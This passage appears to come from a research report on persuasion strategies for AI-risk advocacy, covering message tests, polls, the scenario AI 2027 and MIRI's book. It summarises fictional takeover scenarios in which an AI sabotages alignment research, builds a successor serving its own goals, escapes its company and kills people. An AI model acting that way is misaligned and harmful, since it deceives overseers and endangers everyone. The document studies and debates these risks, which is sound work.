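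The evidence on exponential growth is much better. When a quantity keeps doubling, people tend to project it as if it grew by equal steps, so their estimates are far too low. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports a study in which people estimated the spread of a disease whose cases grew by 26% a day. The right answer was about a million, but the median guess was 15,000. Other participants heard nearly the same growth described as a doubling every three days. Their median guess was 256,000, and 67% underestimated the growth or otherwise showed the bias, compared with 90% of the first group.

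Helping people with the arithmetic can also change their opinions about policy. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast told Americans that COVID-19 cases were doubling every three days and asked them to forecast the number of cases 15 days later (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). Some answered straight away, while others worked up to the answer in three-day steps. The second group's forecasts were 173% higher, and they supported social distancing more.

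So advocates could respond to this bias by explaining growth better, without changing the subject. But this is harder with AI than with a virus. In March 2020, anyone could look up the case counts and see them doubling. Help with the arithmetic won't persuade someone who doubts that AI will keep speeding up its own development, because that person rejects the premise.

The self-reference effect is a well-established effect on memory. *An online paradigm for exploring the self-reference effect* describes over 100 studies in which people remembered information better after relating it to themselves, for instance by considering whether the word "stubborn" describes them instead of what it rhymes with. Advertising researchers have also linked self-reference to persuasion, according to *The Moderating Effects of Self-Referencing and Relational-Interdependent Self-Construal in Anti-Smoking Advertising*.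 Even so, people can worry about AI without worrying for themselves. When Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decisions, asked people about AI, they were more concerned about its effects on society than on their own lives.

Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of such mechanisms in the case of AI. Their advice could be right even if their psychological explanation is wrong, because they also tested messages on the public.

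### The message test

In a survey on 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans were asked which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

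This method is called best-worst scoring. Suppose a message about chatbots in schools appears 300 times, and people pick it as best 120 times and as worst 45 times. Its score is (120 − 45) / 300, or +0.25. Scores range from −1, for a message always picked as worst, to +1, for one always picked as best. The method forces people to choose between messages, whereas on a rating scale many would call every message important. Each message in this test appeared about 3,500 times, so luck should have had little influence on the scores.

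People pick one best and one worst message in every question, so the scores of all the messages must average about zero. A negative score therefore shows only that people preferred other messages, and some themes will get one even if every message tested would move people to act.

Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children second. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, so that theme's success did not depend on the wording of one message. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst more often than as best, and existential risk scored lowest.

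It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six, so the abstract's claim that it was the lowest theme "across all demographics" is overstated. Inequality did especially well with people aged 25 to 34, mental health with people aged 35 to 44, and weapons of mass destruction with Trump voters and the oldest participants. Messages about children appealed more to women than to men.

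Some of these results fit poorly with the proposed causes. People aged 65 and over, particularly those with adult children, responded most strongly to messages about jobs, although most people of that age have retired. People without children ranked the children theme second. Both groups may have had relatives in mind, or they may care about other people in general. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored higher than those about inequality and mental health, when they should have done badly if thoughts of death put people off. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the score for weapons to current worries about global security.

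The test also can't show whether any message changed anyone's views or led anyone to act. Someone who already worries about jobs may pick a message about jobs because she agrees with it, in which case reading it changes nothing. A warning about extinction could change her views more, even if she finds it less compelling.

Three wordings are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One of the mental-health messages, in which the speaker describes an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real, did so badly that the theme's average would have been zero without it. One or two weak messages could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way. Trippenbach and his co-authors call for tests of more messages. Their organisations work on campaigns of this kind, so it would help if researchers with no stake in the result repeated the test.

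Despite the low score, around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI in polls that *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites. The Seismic Foundation found similar levels of concern about AI's effect on jobs (57%) and relationships (60%) when it surveyed some 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025. People who worry about all of these dangers may still put jobs first when they have to choose.

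The focus groups are a reason for caution about the winning theme. Participants repeatedly mentioned Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who had also killed himself, as examples of the worst that AI could do. But they rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The exceptions were well-educated, politically active users of AI, some of whom blamed capitalism or "the tech bros". A message about jobs might lead many of the others to take a course rather than write to a legislator.

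### Worry about jobs and willingness to act

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested how messages about jobs affect readers. They ran a preregistered experiment in October and early November 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Three groups each read a different statement about AI and automation by an invented politician, and a fourth group read none. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote the technology. The balanced statement combined the two.

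Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. The table shows the answers of the group that read nothing and, below them, how many percentage points higher or lower the other groups' answers were.

| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
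| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement is the closest to a campaign about job loss. It convinced more people that politicians should act, but it didn't make them more willing to act themselves.

Participants who had chosen a petition got a link to it at the end of the survey. Almost 43% of the whole sample had said they would sign, and about 3% did. Of the signatures, 52% were for the balanced petition, 36% for the pessimistic one and 12% for the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues could not trace signatures back to the statements people had read, so it is unknown whether the pessimistic statement led to more signatures or fewer. Signing was public and took an extra step, which may explain much of the drop. But real political action also takes extra steps, and the message test of October 2025 measured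 only what people thought would make them act.

The statements' effect on views about policy did not last either. It was no longer detectable about two months later, when 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey.

A single statement is a poor substitute for a campaign that runs for years. Many participants were also already pessimistic. In the group that read no statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A message can do little to mobilise people who already agree with it, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic.

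None of the statements changed how likely participants thought they were to lose their own jobs, and Battiston and colleagues conclude that people worried more about society than about themselves. Other surveys support this conclusion. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that support for regulating AI in seven countries did not differ by occupation. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 79% of Americans worry that the government has no plan for the displacement of entire industries.

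The same pollster found that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a system that already favours the elite. This could help a campaign about jobs, because American voters rank the cost of living as their top issue. It could also hurt the campaign, because a politician can respond to worries about bills and wages with a tax cut and do nothing about AI.

### Harm to children and rogue machines

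Harm to children has a clearer link to politics. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. Each participant heard about one position on AI held by a Democratic or Republican candidate in their district, chosen at random, and said whether it would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Candidates of both parties gained support when they wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans who wanted to block state AI laws lost support in the states where Trump had done best.

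Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor judges of what would change their vote, but the random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair. None of the candidates campaigned on job loss or extinction, so the experiment can't show whether children are a better theme than either.

The survey also included five unattributed quotations about AI. Among voters, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI is "against the working man". Between 32% and 38% agreed with each of three enthusiastic quotations, from Sam Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen and the White House adviser David Sacks. The pope's sentence is more abstract than Hawley's and doesn't mention a threat to anyone's livelihood. It is also very hard to disagree with, and people may agree with a sentence without wanting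 to act on it.

The result most relevant to advocates comes from asking participants whether a company should face major fines or penalties for each of five things its AI system might do.

| What the AI does | Would penalise the company |
|---|---|
| Convinces a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gives instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Goes rogue and shuts down a power plant | 69% |
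| Causes a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gives a student incorrect study help | 43% |

The rogue system is the kind of machine that advocates warn about, and it has no particular connection to the participant's family. Yet almost exactly as many people wanted to penalise the company for it as for a teenager's death. A power plant going dark is easy to picture, unlike extinction, so part of the advantage that jobs and children had in the message test may come from being easy to picture. If so, advocates could get some of that advantage by describing a specific accident while still talking about uncontrolled AI.

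The comparison is limited because people were judging a company after the event, when they didn't have to consider how likely it was. Penalties also can't remedy extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the money.

### The dispute over strategy

Supporters of the switch to present harms expect public anger about those harms to force politicians to regulate AI. They don't claim that saving jobs or protecting children would by itself prevent extinction, but they expect some of the resulting rules to work against larger dangers too. Trippenbach and colleagues list safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability, transparency requirements and whistleblower protection. A government might introduce any of these because of concern about chatbots and suicide, and would then have inspectors and legal powers that it could use against more dangerous systems. Trippenbach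 and colleagues also cite environmental policy as a precedent because separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting political cause.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar case. Its author has few objections to the arguments about catastrophe, but questions whether they move anyone outside AI safety. Some evidence also suggests that the public doesn't need to believe in catastrophe to back the policies advocates want. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), people in focus groups supported six measures, including government tests of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

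The obvious danger is that the public will settle for narrow rules. An age limit may satisfy parents who want protection from chatbots, but it does nothing about a system that escapes human control. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves warn that campaigns could end in "shallow interventions" such as age restrictions or symbolic bans, which might calm the public without giving regulators any new powers. Companies could also dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. They reply that advocates must keep going after the first success and present each harm as a sign that AI needs regulation in general. They call the environmental precedent a heuristic, not a prediction, and give no example of a rule against one harm from AI that later grew into protection against catastrophe.

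Job loss scored highest in the message test, but it may be the theme least likely to produce the rules that advocates want. Talking about children seems more promising, because liability for harm to children gives companies a reason to test their products, and a regulator that can demand one kind of test can more easily demand another. Worry about jobs leads to different policies. Those that Battiston and colleagues offered participants included taxes on robots, a universal income, unemployment benefits and training, along with stronger regulation of AI. In the survey by Toscano and Stone, 76% wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI. Such measures could help workers a great deal, but most would not affect the development of more powerful systems.

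People may also assume that a campaign about job loss is concerned only with job loss. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined reactions to the 2023 extinction statement and noted that comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war might provoke a backlash, but might also keep people from thinking the warning is only about something like job loss. A campaign about job loss gives up that benefit, and its supporters may see no need for limits on AI beyond those that protect workers.

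A coalition built on present harms could also break up. Trade unions, parents' groups and people who fear extinction want different things, and a company or government could placate one of them by funding retraining or adding parental controls. Some campaigners against present harms would be reluctant to join because they regard talk of extinction as a distraction, although the experiments at the University of Zurich found no sign that it distracts readers from those harms.

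Supporters can answer that the members of a coalition need to agree only on the next law, not on why they want it. Trump and Harris voters both favour liability for harm to children, and the statements in the three-country experiment made people's choice of petitions less polarised. A campaign about extinction alone would be more united, but if the polls are right, it would start with very few voters who put AI among their top issues because of extinction risk.

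The last objection is that an advocate who fears extinction but talks only about jobs misleads listeners about what the campaign is for. If they find out, they may feel used, and opponents could call every campaign about children a front for something else. Trippenbach and his co-authors did publish their plan, including the aim of reducing existential risks, but few people who see a campaign's advertisements will read a paper about its strategy.

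Many advocates do care about jobs and children for their own sake, and nobody has to give every reason for a policy each time they defend it. A doctor whose patient has stopped listening to talk of cancer may truthfully tell him how much money cigarettes cost. But if cigarettes became cheap, the patient would have no reason left to quit. Similarly, people who want to limit AI only because of jobs would have no reason to do so if AI turned out to create more jobs than it destroyed. Advocates can avoid this by starting with present harms and then going on to extinction, as Engagious did in its focus groups, but they still have to make extinction believable.

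## Telling the risk as a dated scenario

One way to make extinction believable is to describe, event by event, how it would happen. *AI 2027* (2025), an online scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, does this with a date for each step. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI. In *AI 2027*, extinction comes only after a long chain of events, and in only one of the two endings, whereas the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published the same year, has its conclusion in its title.

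### How the story works

The main character is a company called OpenBrain, which the co-authors invented so as not to single out a real one.

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | With AI's help, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than it otherwise could |
| Mid-2026 | China starts to merge its AI research into a single national effort |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs, and 10,000 people protest in Washington |
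| Early 2027 | AI can do almost all coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model |
| Late 2027 | AI becomes much better than the best humans at every mental task |
| 2028–2029 | Robots build factories that build more robots |
| 2030 | In one ending, AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon |

In 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that the company's AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with people's, and that it is sabotaging research meant to correct this. Someone resigns and leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. The story splits when a committee of officials and company staff must decide whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

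In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. The AI designs its successor to serve its own goals, and people let it run more and more of the economy and government because it is so capable. It waits to kill them until its robots can keep everything going without human help. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer design, which works, though nobody could have been confident that it would.

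Lifland explained these choices in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The team thought the race ending more likely, but included a second ending to show what success might look like and to avoid seeming too certain. They also tried to write a happy ending that didn't depend on solving the problem in two or three months, but gave up because they couldn't find a realistic way for the world's governments to allow more time.

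They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies in a crisis, and collected comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging, and Lifland thinks the rewrite contributed a lot to the story's success.

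The introduction to *AI 2027* describes the scenario's goal as "predictive accuracy", not recommendation. But Lifland told AXRP that the team also hoped to reach a wide audience, because the danger "feels more pressing or real" in a scenario than in an abstract argument. He had seen many people say that AI might take over, but few work out what that would look like.

### Why detail is persuasive

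People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. Unlike the availability heuristic, it also covers events that have never happened. The blog post *On AI Doom* attributes to this habit the common reaction that extinction by AI is too outlandish to consider.

The post's main example is the American stockpile of medical supplies in 2019. It held 12 million usable N95 masks, against an estimated 3.5 billion needed in a respiratory pandemic. Its managers asked Congress for $1 billion, mostly for anthrax and smallpox vaccines. The post suggests that the stockpile's director could easily picture an anthrax attack, having lived through the one in 2001, but could not picture a pandemic. This is a plausible reading of one budget, but officials also had ordinary reasons to prepare for a kind of attack that had already happened.

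If the heuristic is at work, *AI 2027* should make extinction seem more likely by describing the steps from the present to that outcome. When Carlsmith tried to imagine how AI would kill people, he could come up only with "nano-bots", but a reader of the scenario can think of a theft, a leaked memo, a committee vote and a zone full of robot factories.

Each event also gives a reason for the next. The theft explains why China is so close behind, which explains why the committee is afraid to stop. Yudkowsky describes an experiment, published in 1983, that shows how much such a reason can matter. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *followed by* a suspension of relations.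 The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although the countries could also suspend relations without an invasion. Presumably the invasion supplied a cause that the first group had not thought of.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* predicts that a story like *AI 2027* will fail to persuade the public, because people who underestimate exponential growth will find the later events unrealistic. But the scenario's dated steps may help readers estimate that growth, as the three-day steps did in the COVID-19 experiment. In the scenario, AI multiplies the pace of OpenBrain's research by 1.5 in early 2026, then by 2, and by 3 in January 2027.

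### The conjunction fallacy

Adding an event to a story cannot make the story more probable, because the new event must happen as well as everything in the shorter version. People who judge the longer version more likely commit the conjunction fallacy.

In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked 88 students to rank several statements about her by probability, and 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first statement can't be more probable than the second. Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist.

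A second experiment, with real money, avoids that problem. Tversky and Kahneman showed 125 students a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered them $25 if the sequence they chose came up in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, yet 65% of the students bet on it, apparently because the extra green made it look more typical of the die.

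The same error can affect what people will pay to avoid a danger. Business students about to travel to Bangkok offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip, which included that flight. An advocate might conclude that a specific threat will get more attention than a general one, but Yudkowsky warns that people will spend too much on the threat in the story and too little on defences that would work against many threats.

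A story's probability falls quickly as steps are added. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the first five happen is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. For all ten it is about 35%, so the story as told will probably not come true. Yet a reader who finds every step convincing may find the ending convincing too, and may even become surer along the way as the events explain one another.

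### One story among many

Defenders of scenarios reply that nobody expects the exact story to happen. The story stands for a class of outcomes, and the class can be much more likely than any one member. AI might still escape human control even if China never steals the model, and it might then kill people with something other than a biological weapon.

The reply is correct, but a defender who makes it still has to say how likely extinction is by another route if the story fails, which the story itself doesn't include. In the ten-step example, a critic who multiplies the steps and stops at 35% has assumed that there is no other route. If extinction still follows in half of the 65% of cases where the story fails, its total probability is about 67%, and if it follows in only a tenth of them, about 41%.

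Some steps in a scenario are easier to replace than others. Lifland says the team tried to choose the most likely option on the most important questions, such as when powerful AI would arrive and whether it would be misaligned, and then filled in details they knew were improbable. For instance, they gave the AI a specific set of goals that Lifland recalls thinking was only about 10% or 20% likely. Many other goals would have led to the same ending.

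The final step, from AI control to human extinction, is less certain. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, and recalls that many of the co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. Lifland argues that keeping people alive would take few of such an AI's resources, so even a slight concern for them might be enough. Lifland still regards losing control to AI as a disaster, but a reader who concludes that an AI takeover means certain extinction is more confident than Lifland is.

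Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and write a story that is too dull. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include an extraordinary event, although the chance of at least one in two years is about 52%. Lifland thinks that *AI 2027* probably had too few such events, but adds that each one gives critics something improbable to point at.

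Yudkowsky observes that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. Human extinction in the next century is such an event because it could happen in many ways, some of them unforeseen, but a list of possibilities makes a poor story. Yudkowsky also applies the point to reassurances. If someone says that five separate safeguards keep a danger under control, and the failure of any one would be fatal, each extra safeguard in the explanation may sound comforting while making it less likely that all of them hold.

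### Who read it and how they responded

The scenario got about as much attention as Lifland had expected in the best 10% of outcomes. Yoshua Bengio recommended it as a way to notice important questions, while cautioning that nobody can foresee the future. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read it. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, according to the AI Futures Project.

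It is hard to say whether the story changed Vance's mind. He treated a pause in AI development as conceivable if AI began to escape human control, but worried that China would gain from a pause. One commentator concluded that the scenario had failed, because Vance still thought in terms of an arms race. Another thought that getting a vice president to mention a pause at all was a triumph for any single piece of writing. The story gives readers grounds for Vance's worry, because the committee finds it so hard to stop with China close behind.

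The scenario's detail didn't stop people from associating it with science fiction. Introducing Kokotajlo on the *New York Times* podcast Interesting Times, the host, Ross Douthat, asked when Skynet would be fully operational and welcomed him as "herald of the apocalypse". Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, noted that some readers praised the scenario's clarity and others doubted its "speculative leaps".

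A blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the team's model for estimating when powerful AI would arrive. Lifland told AXRP that some of the criticisms were right and that the team had changed the model in response, but he rejected titotal's view that such exercises have little value. The team had offered thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios, but the entries disappointed Lifland.

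The title *AI 2027* led more readers to focus on timing than the team had expected. Some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was the team's *modal* year, the single most likely one, rather than their median, the year by which they thought powerful AI more likely than not to arrive. Someone might give 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, and still think powerful AI will probably arrive after 2030. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained this in a footnote from the start and later moved the explanation to the foreword, adding that the co-authors' medians had ranged from 2028 to 2035. A title that gave this range would have been more accurate but would have attracted fewer readers.

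### How the dates stand in late 2026

Unlike a vague warning, a dated one can be shown to be late, and the team has graded its own story in public. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Kokotajlo's forecasts have also moved back and forth. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that his median date for an AI that could replace all of a leading company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

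By August the team put the pace at 70–90%, depending on the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) judged the chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate, because China did not seem to have merged its AI projects.

The forecast then changed sharply. METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that AI had therefore multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7, a level the story reaches five months later. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. All the forecasters now expected that by the end of 2027 an AI would do research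 so well that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than work without it. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replied that they had changed their views too much because of one report. METR studied AI's effect on AI research, so its findings can't show whether an AI that excels at such research would soon excel at everything else. Anthropic had probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration.

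Tadepalli also distrusts what researchers say about their own productivity. In informal polls at Anthropic, researchers reported speed-ups of up to twelvefold. Tadepalli calculates that even with a sevenfold gain, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of their colleagues rather than go back from the company's newest AI to an older model. That implies a gain of only about 1.3 times, though the gain over having no AI at all should be larger.

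Other forecasters also brought their dates forward. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI could take over within six to twelve months. The same round-up has a section on the many sceptics.

An advocate can now truthfully say that the most famous scenario looks roughly on schedule, which was harder to say in February. This is evidence that its authors understand how fast AI is improving. It is much weaker evidence that the scenario's ending is right, because an AI could speed up research exactly as described without wanting to deceive or kill anyone. A reader who has seen the early predictions come true may treat that as equally good evidence for the ending.

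*AI 2027* forecast how prominent AI would be among the public's concerns, which is its most important prediction for persuasion. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls this the scenario's biggest error, because the survey the team had chosen showed no rise. The team suspects that it picked a poor measure, since AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier. But AI's low ranking in that survey fits the election-year polls, in which few voters put AI among their top issues. The scenario may therefore not have reached many voters, though it did reach the vice president.

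In July 2026 the team published a second scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which describes what they think governments *should* do. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2027* had given readers little idea of how to prevent the danger it described, so *AI 2040* may help those who believed the first scenario but thought nothing could be done. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending the right policy even to an audience that would probably not listen.

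### A film that reached the public

Advocates who want a story to move the public as well as specialists often point to *The Day After*. The film follows ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri through a nuclear attack and its aftermath, and about 100 million Americans watched it when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. In the popular account, it turned the public and President Reagan towards arms control. Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him depressed.

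The size of the audience does not show that the film changed what people believed. Viewers may have been more worried than other people beforehand, and people who read a newspaper that week heard about the film even if they did not watch it. To isolate the film's effect, researchers have to question people before and after the broadcast and compare those who watched with those who did not. Reagan's diary records how one viewer felt, and he had other reasons to want fewer nuclear weapons.

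*From Catastrophic to Concrete* credits the film's success to the pictures of Hiroshima and the wartime memories that viewers brought to it. Takeover by AI has no such precedent. The paper adds that people with their own memories of the war built the movement against the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. That movement shows that such memories can lead people to act, but it came decades before the film, so it is not evidence of what the film achieved.

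Few of the Americans watching had been bombed themselves, and the youngest knew the war only from books and television. For them, pictures of a distant city must have been enough. But viewers in 1983 already knew from those pictures that the weapon worked, so the film only had to make them imagine a nuclear bomb destroying Kansas City, not persuade them that one could.

*AI 2027* has to convince readers that a machine could take over and help them picture it happening. Vivid detail helps them picture it, but they need evidence to believe it could happen, and detail without evidence gives a sceptical reader more to doubt.

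## Stating the extinction risk directly

An advocate can also leave out the story and tell people that AI will probably kill everyone. Many advocates avoid this because they fear that listeners will take them for cranks. Extinction did come last when Americans chose between short messages about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks this caution is a mistake.

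### The case against softening the message

MIRI spent two decades mainly researching how to make powerful AI safe, then turned to persuading governments to stop its development. In 2024, MIRI explained that it would not tone down its message because legislators work by compromise, so a bill meant to keep humanity alive will usually lose its force before it becomes law. MIRI expects legislators to resist weakening such a bill only if they understand that AI smarter than people would kill everyone, "including their children". A legislator who has heard only that AI needs better oversight has no reason not to accept a weaker bill.

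MIRI also argued that many other organisations already made the moderate case, often with staff who privately agreed with MIRI. It added that audiences are tired of political language and can tell when someone is manipulating them. For similar reasons, its staff do not exaggerate their demands to gain room to bargain. MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode* explains that if staff call for an international halt lasting decades, they are not secretly hoping to settle for less.

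Nate Soares, MIRI's president, applied the argument to SB 1047, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) recalls advising the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. They weren't, and politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance went on describing AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China or a way for big companies to keep out new ones. Soares thinks a mild bill makes listeners suspicious, because drafters who really believed that everyone was going to die would ask for more than annual safety reports.

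One of the drafters drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views. He puts more weight on the response to the book he was about to publish with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five gave strong praise. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. Legislators who agree with a warning but won't repeat it are not yet much help in passing a law, and endorsing a book as important is easier than voting to shut down an industry.

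Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the danger one believes in, not being rude or sounding certain. The distinction matters because most people who work on AI safety don't share MIRI's view. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) puts MIRI's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity at around 95–99% and his own below 25%. Someone with Alexander's view would be exaggerating if they announced that everyone will die. They could plainly say that there may be a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, which is alarming enough. Alexander also observes that moderates and MIRI each sincerely hold their position and each happen to believe that it makes for better publicity, which is a reason to distrust both sides' claims about publicity.

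Soares rejects the common argument that people should worry about AI even if the chance of disaster is tiny. Huw Price's rule from risk management has roughly this form. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that people hear such appeals all the time and have learned to ignore them. Soares agreed, and thinks advocates who believe the danger is large do damage by falling back on this argument.

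Alexander suspects that people have a similar defence against large dangers. If the warning about AI is true, it changes everything, which would be very inconvenient. Since it isn't obviously true, people conclude that it is false. He admits to treating warnings about falling sperm counts this way. The habit is often sensible, since people would otherwise have upended their lives many times over disasters that never came, but it also left countries unprepared for COVID-19. This explanation rivals the far-mode one, since a person can picture the danger vividly and still dismiss it because believing it would demand too much. If Alexander is right, a blunter warning demands more and so might meet more resistance.

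### The book and its reviewers

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, published on 16 September 2025, argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. Companies train modern AI instead of writing it line by line, so they can't choose what it will want. Evolution similarly shaped humans to reproduce, yet humans use contraception. They argue that an AI with goals different from ours would take the resources people need, and that people would lose to it as they lose to a chess computer. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to halt development, enforced by military strikes if necessary.

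The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* non-fiction bestseller list. MIRI (2025) reported endorsements from people as different as the economist Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and millions of views for the authors' interviews. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI said it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence.

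Critics disagreed sharply about the book. Tom Whipple, science editor of *The Times*, found its claims credible and hoped they were wrong. Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in the *New York Times*, and *New Scientist* recommended working on "problems of science fact" such as climate change instead. Steven Levy of *Wired* wrote that his gut reaction was that the book's scenarios were "too bizarre to be true", though he couldn't be sure they were wrong. Carlsmith had had a similar gut reaction but found the argument stronger.

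Some of the harshest reviews came from readers who already took the subject seriously. Collier's *More Was Possible* found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier work but "significantly less coherent". Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should have been a wake-up call but was a chore to read. A reader who had looked forward to the book complained of "a completely abstract argument" in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

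That complaint suggests that a plain statement of the risk can still be hard to picture. "Everyone dies" is blunt, but it gives a reader no more to picture than "the extinction of humanity" does. The book tries to make extinction easier to picture with a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its company, hacks cryptocurrency accounts and releases a virus that gives people cancer. Alexander thought the story sounded like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi" and preferred the duller events of *AI 2027*, which he had helped to write.

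Sales and reviews don't show whether the book changed anyone's mind, since many buyers presumably agreed with it already.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke for 13 minutes to about 180 people at Harvard. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13. To measure the event's effect, Kestin and Soares compared the answers of the 89 people they could match across anonymous surveys taken before and straight after it (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

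The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if AI companies went largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer was in the 40–60% range before the event and the 60–80% range after it, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. It describes the change better, because a few people changing their answers can move the median a whole range. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 29 people raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

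Newcomers moved most.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

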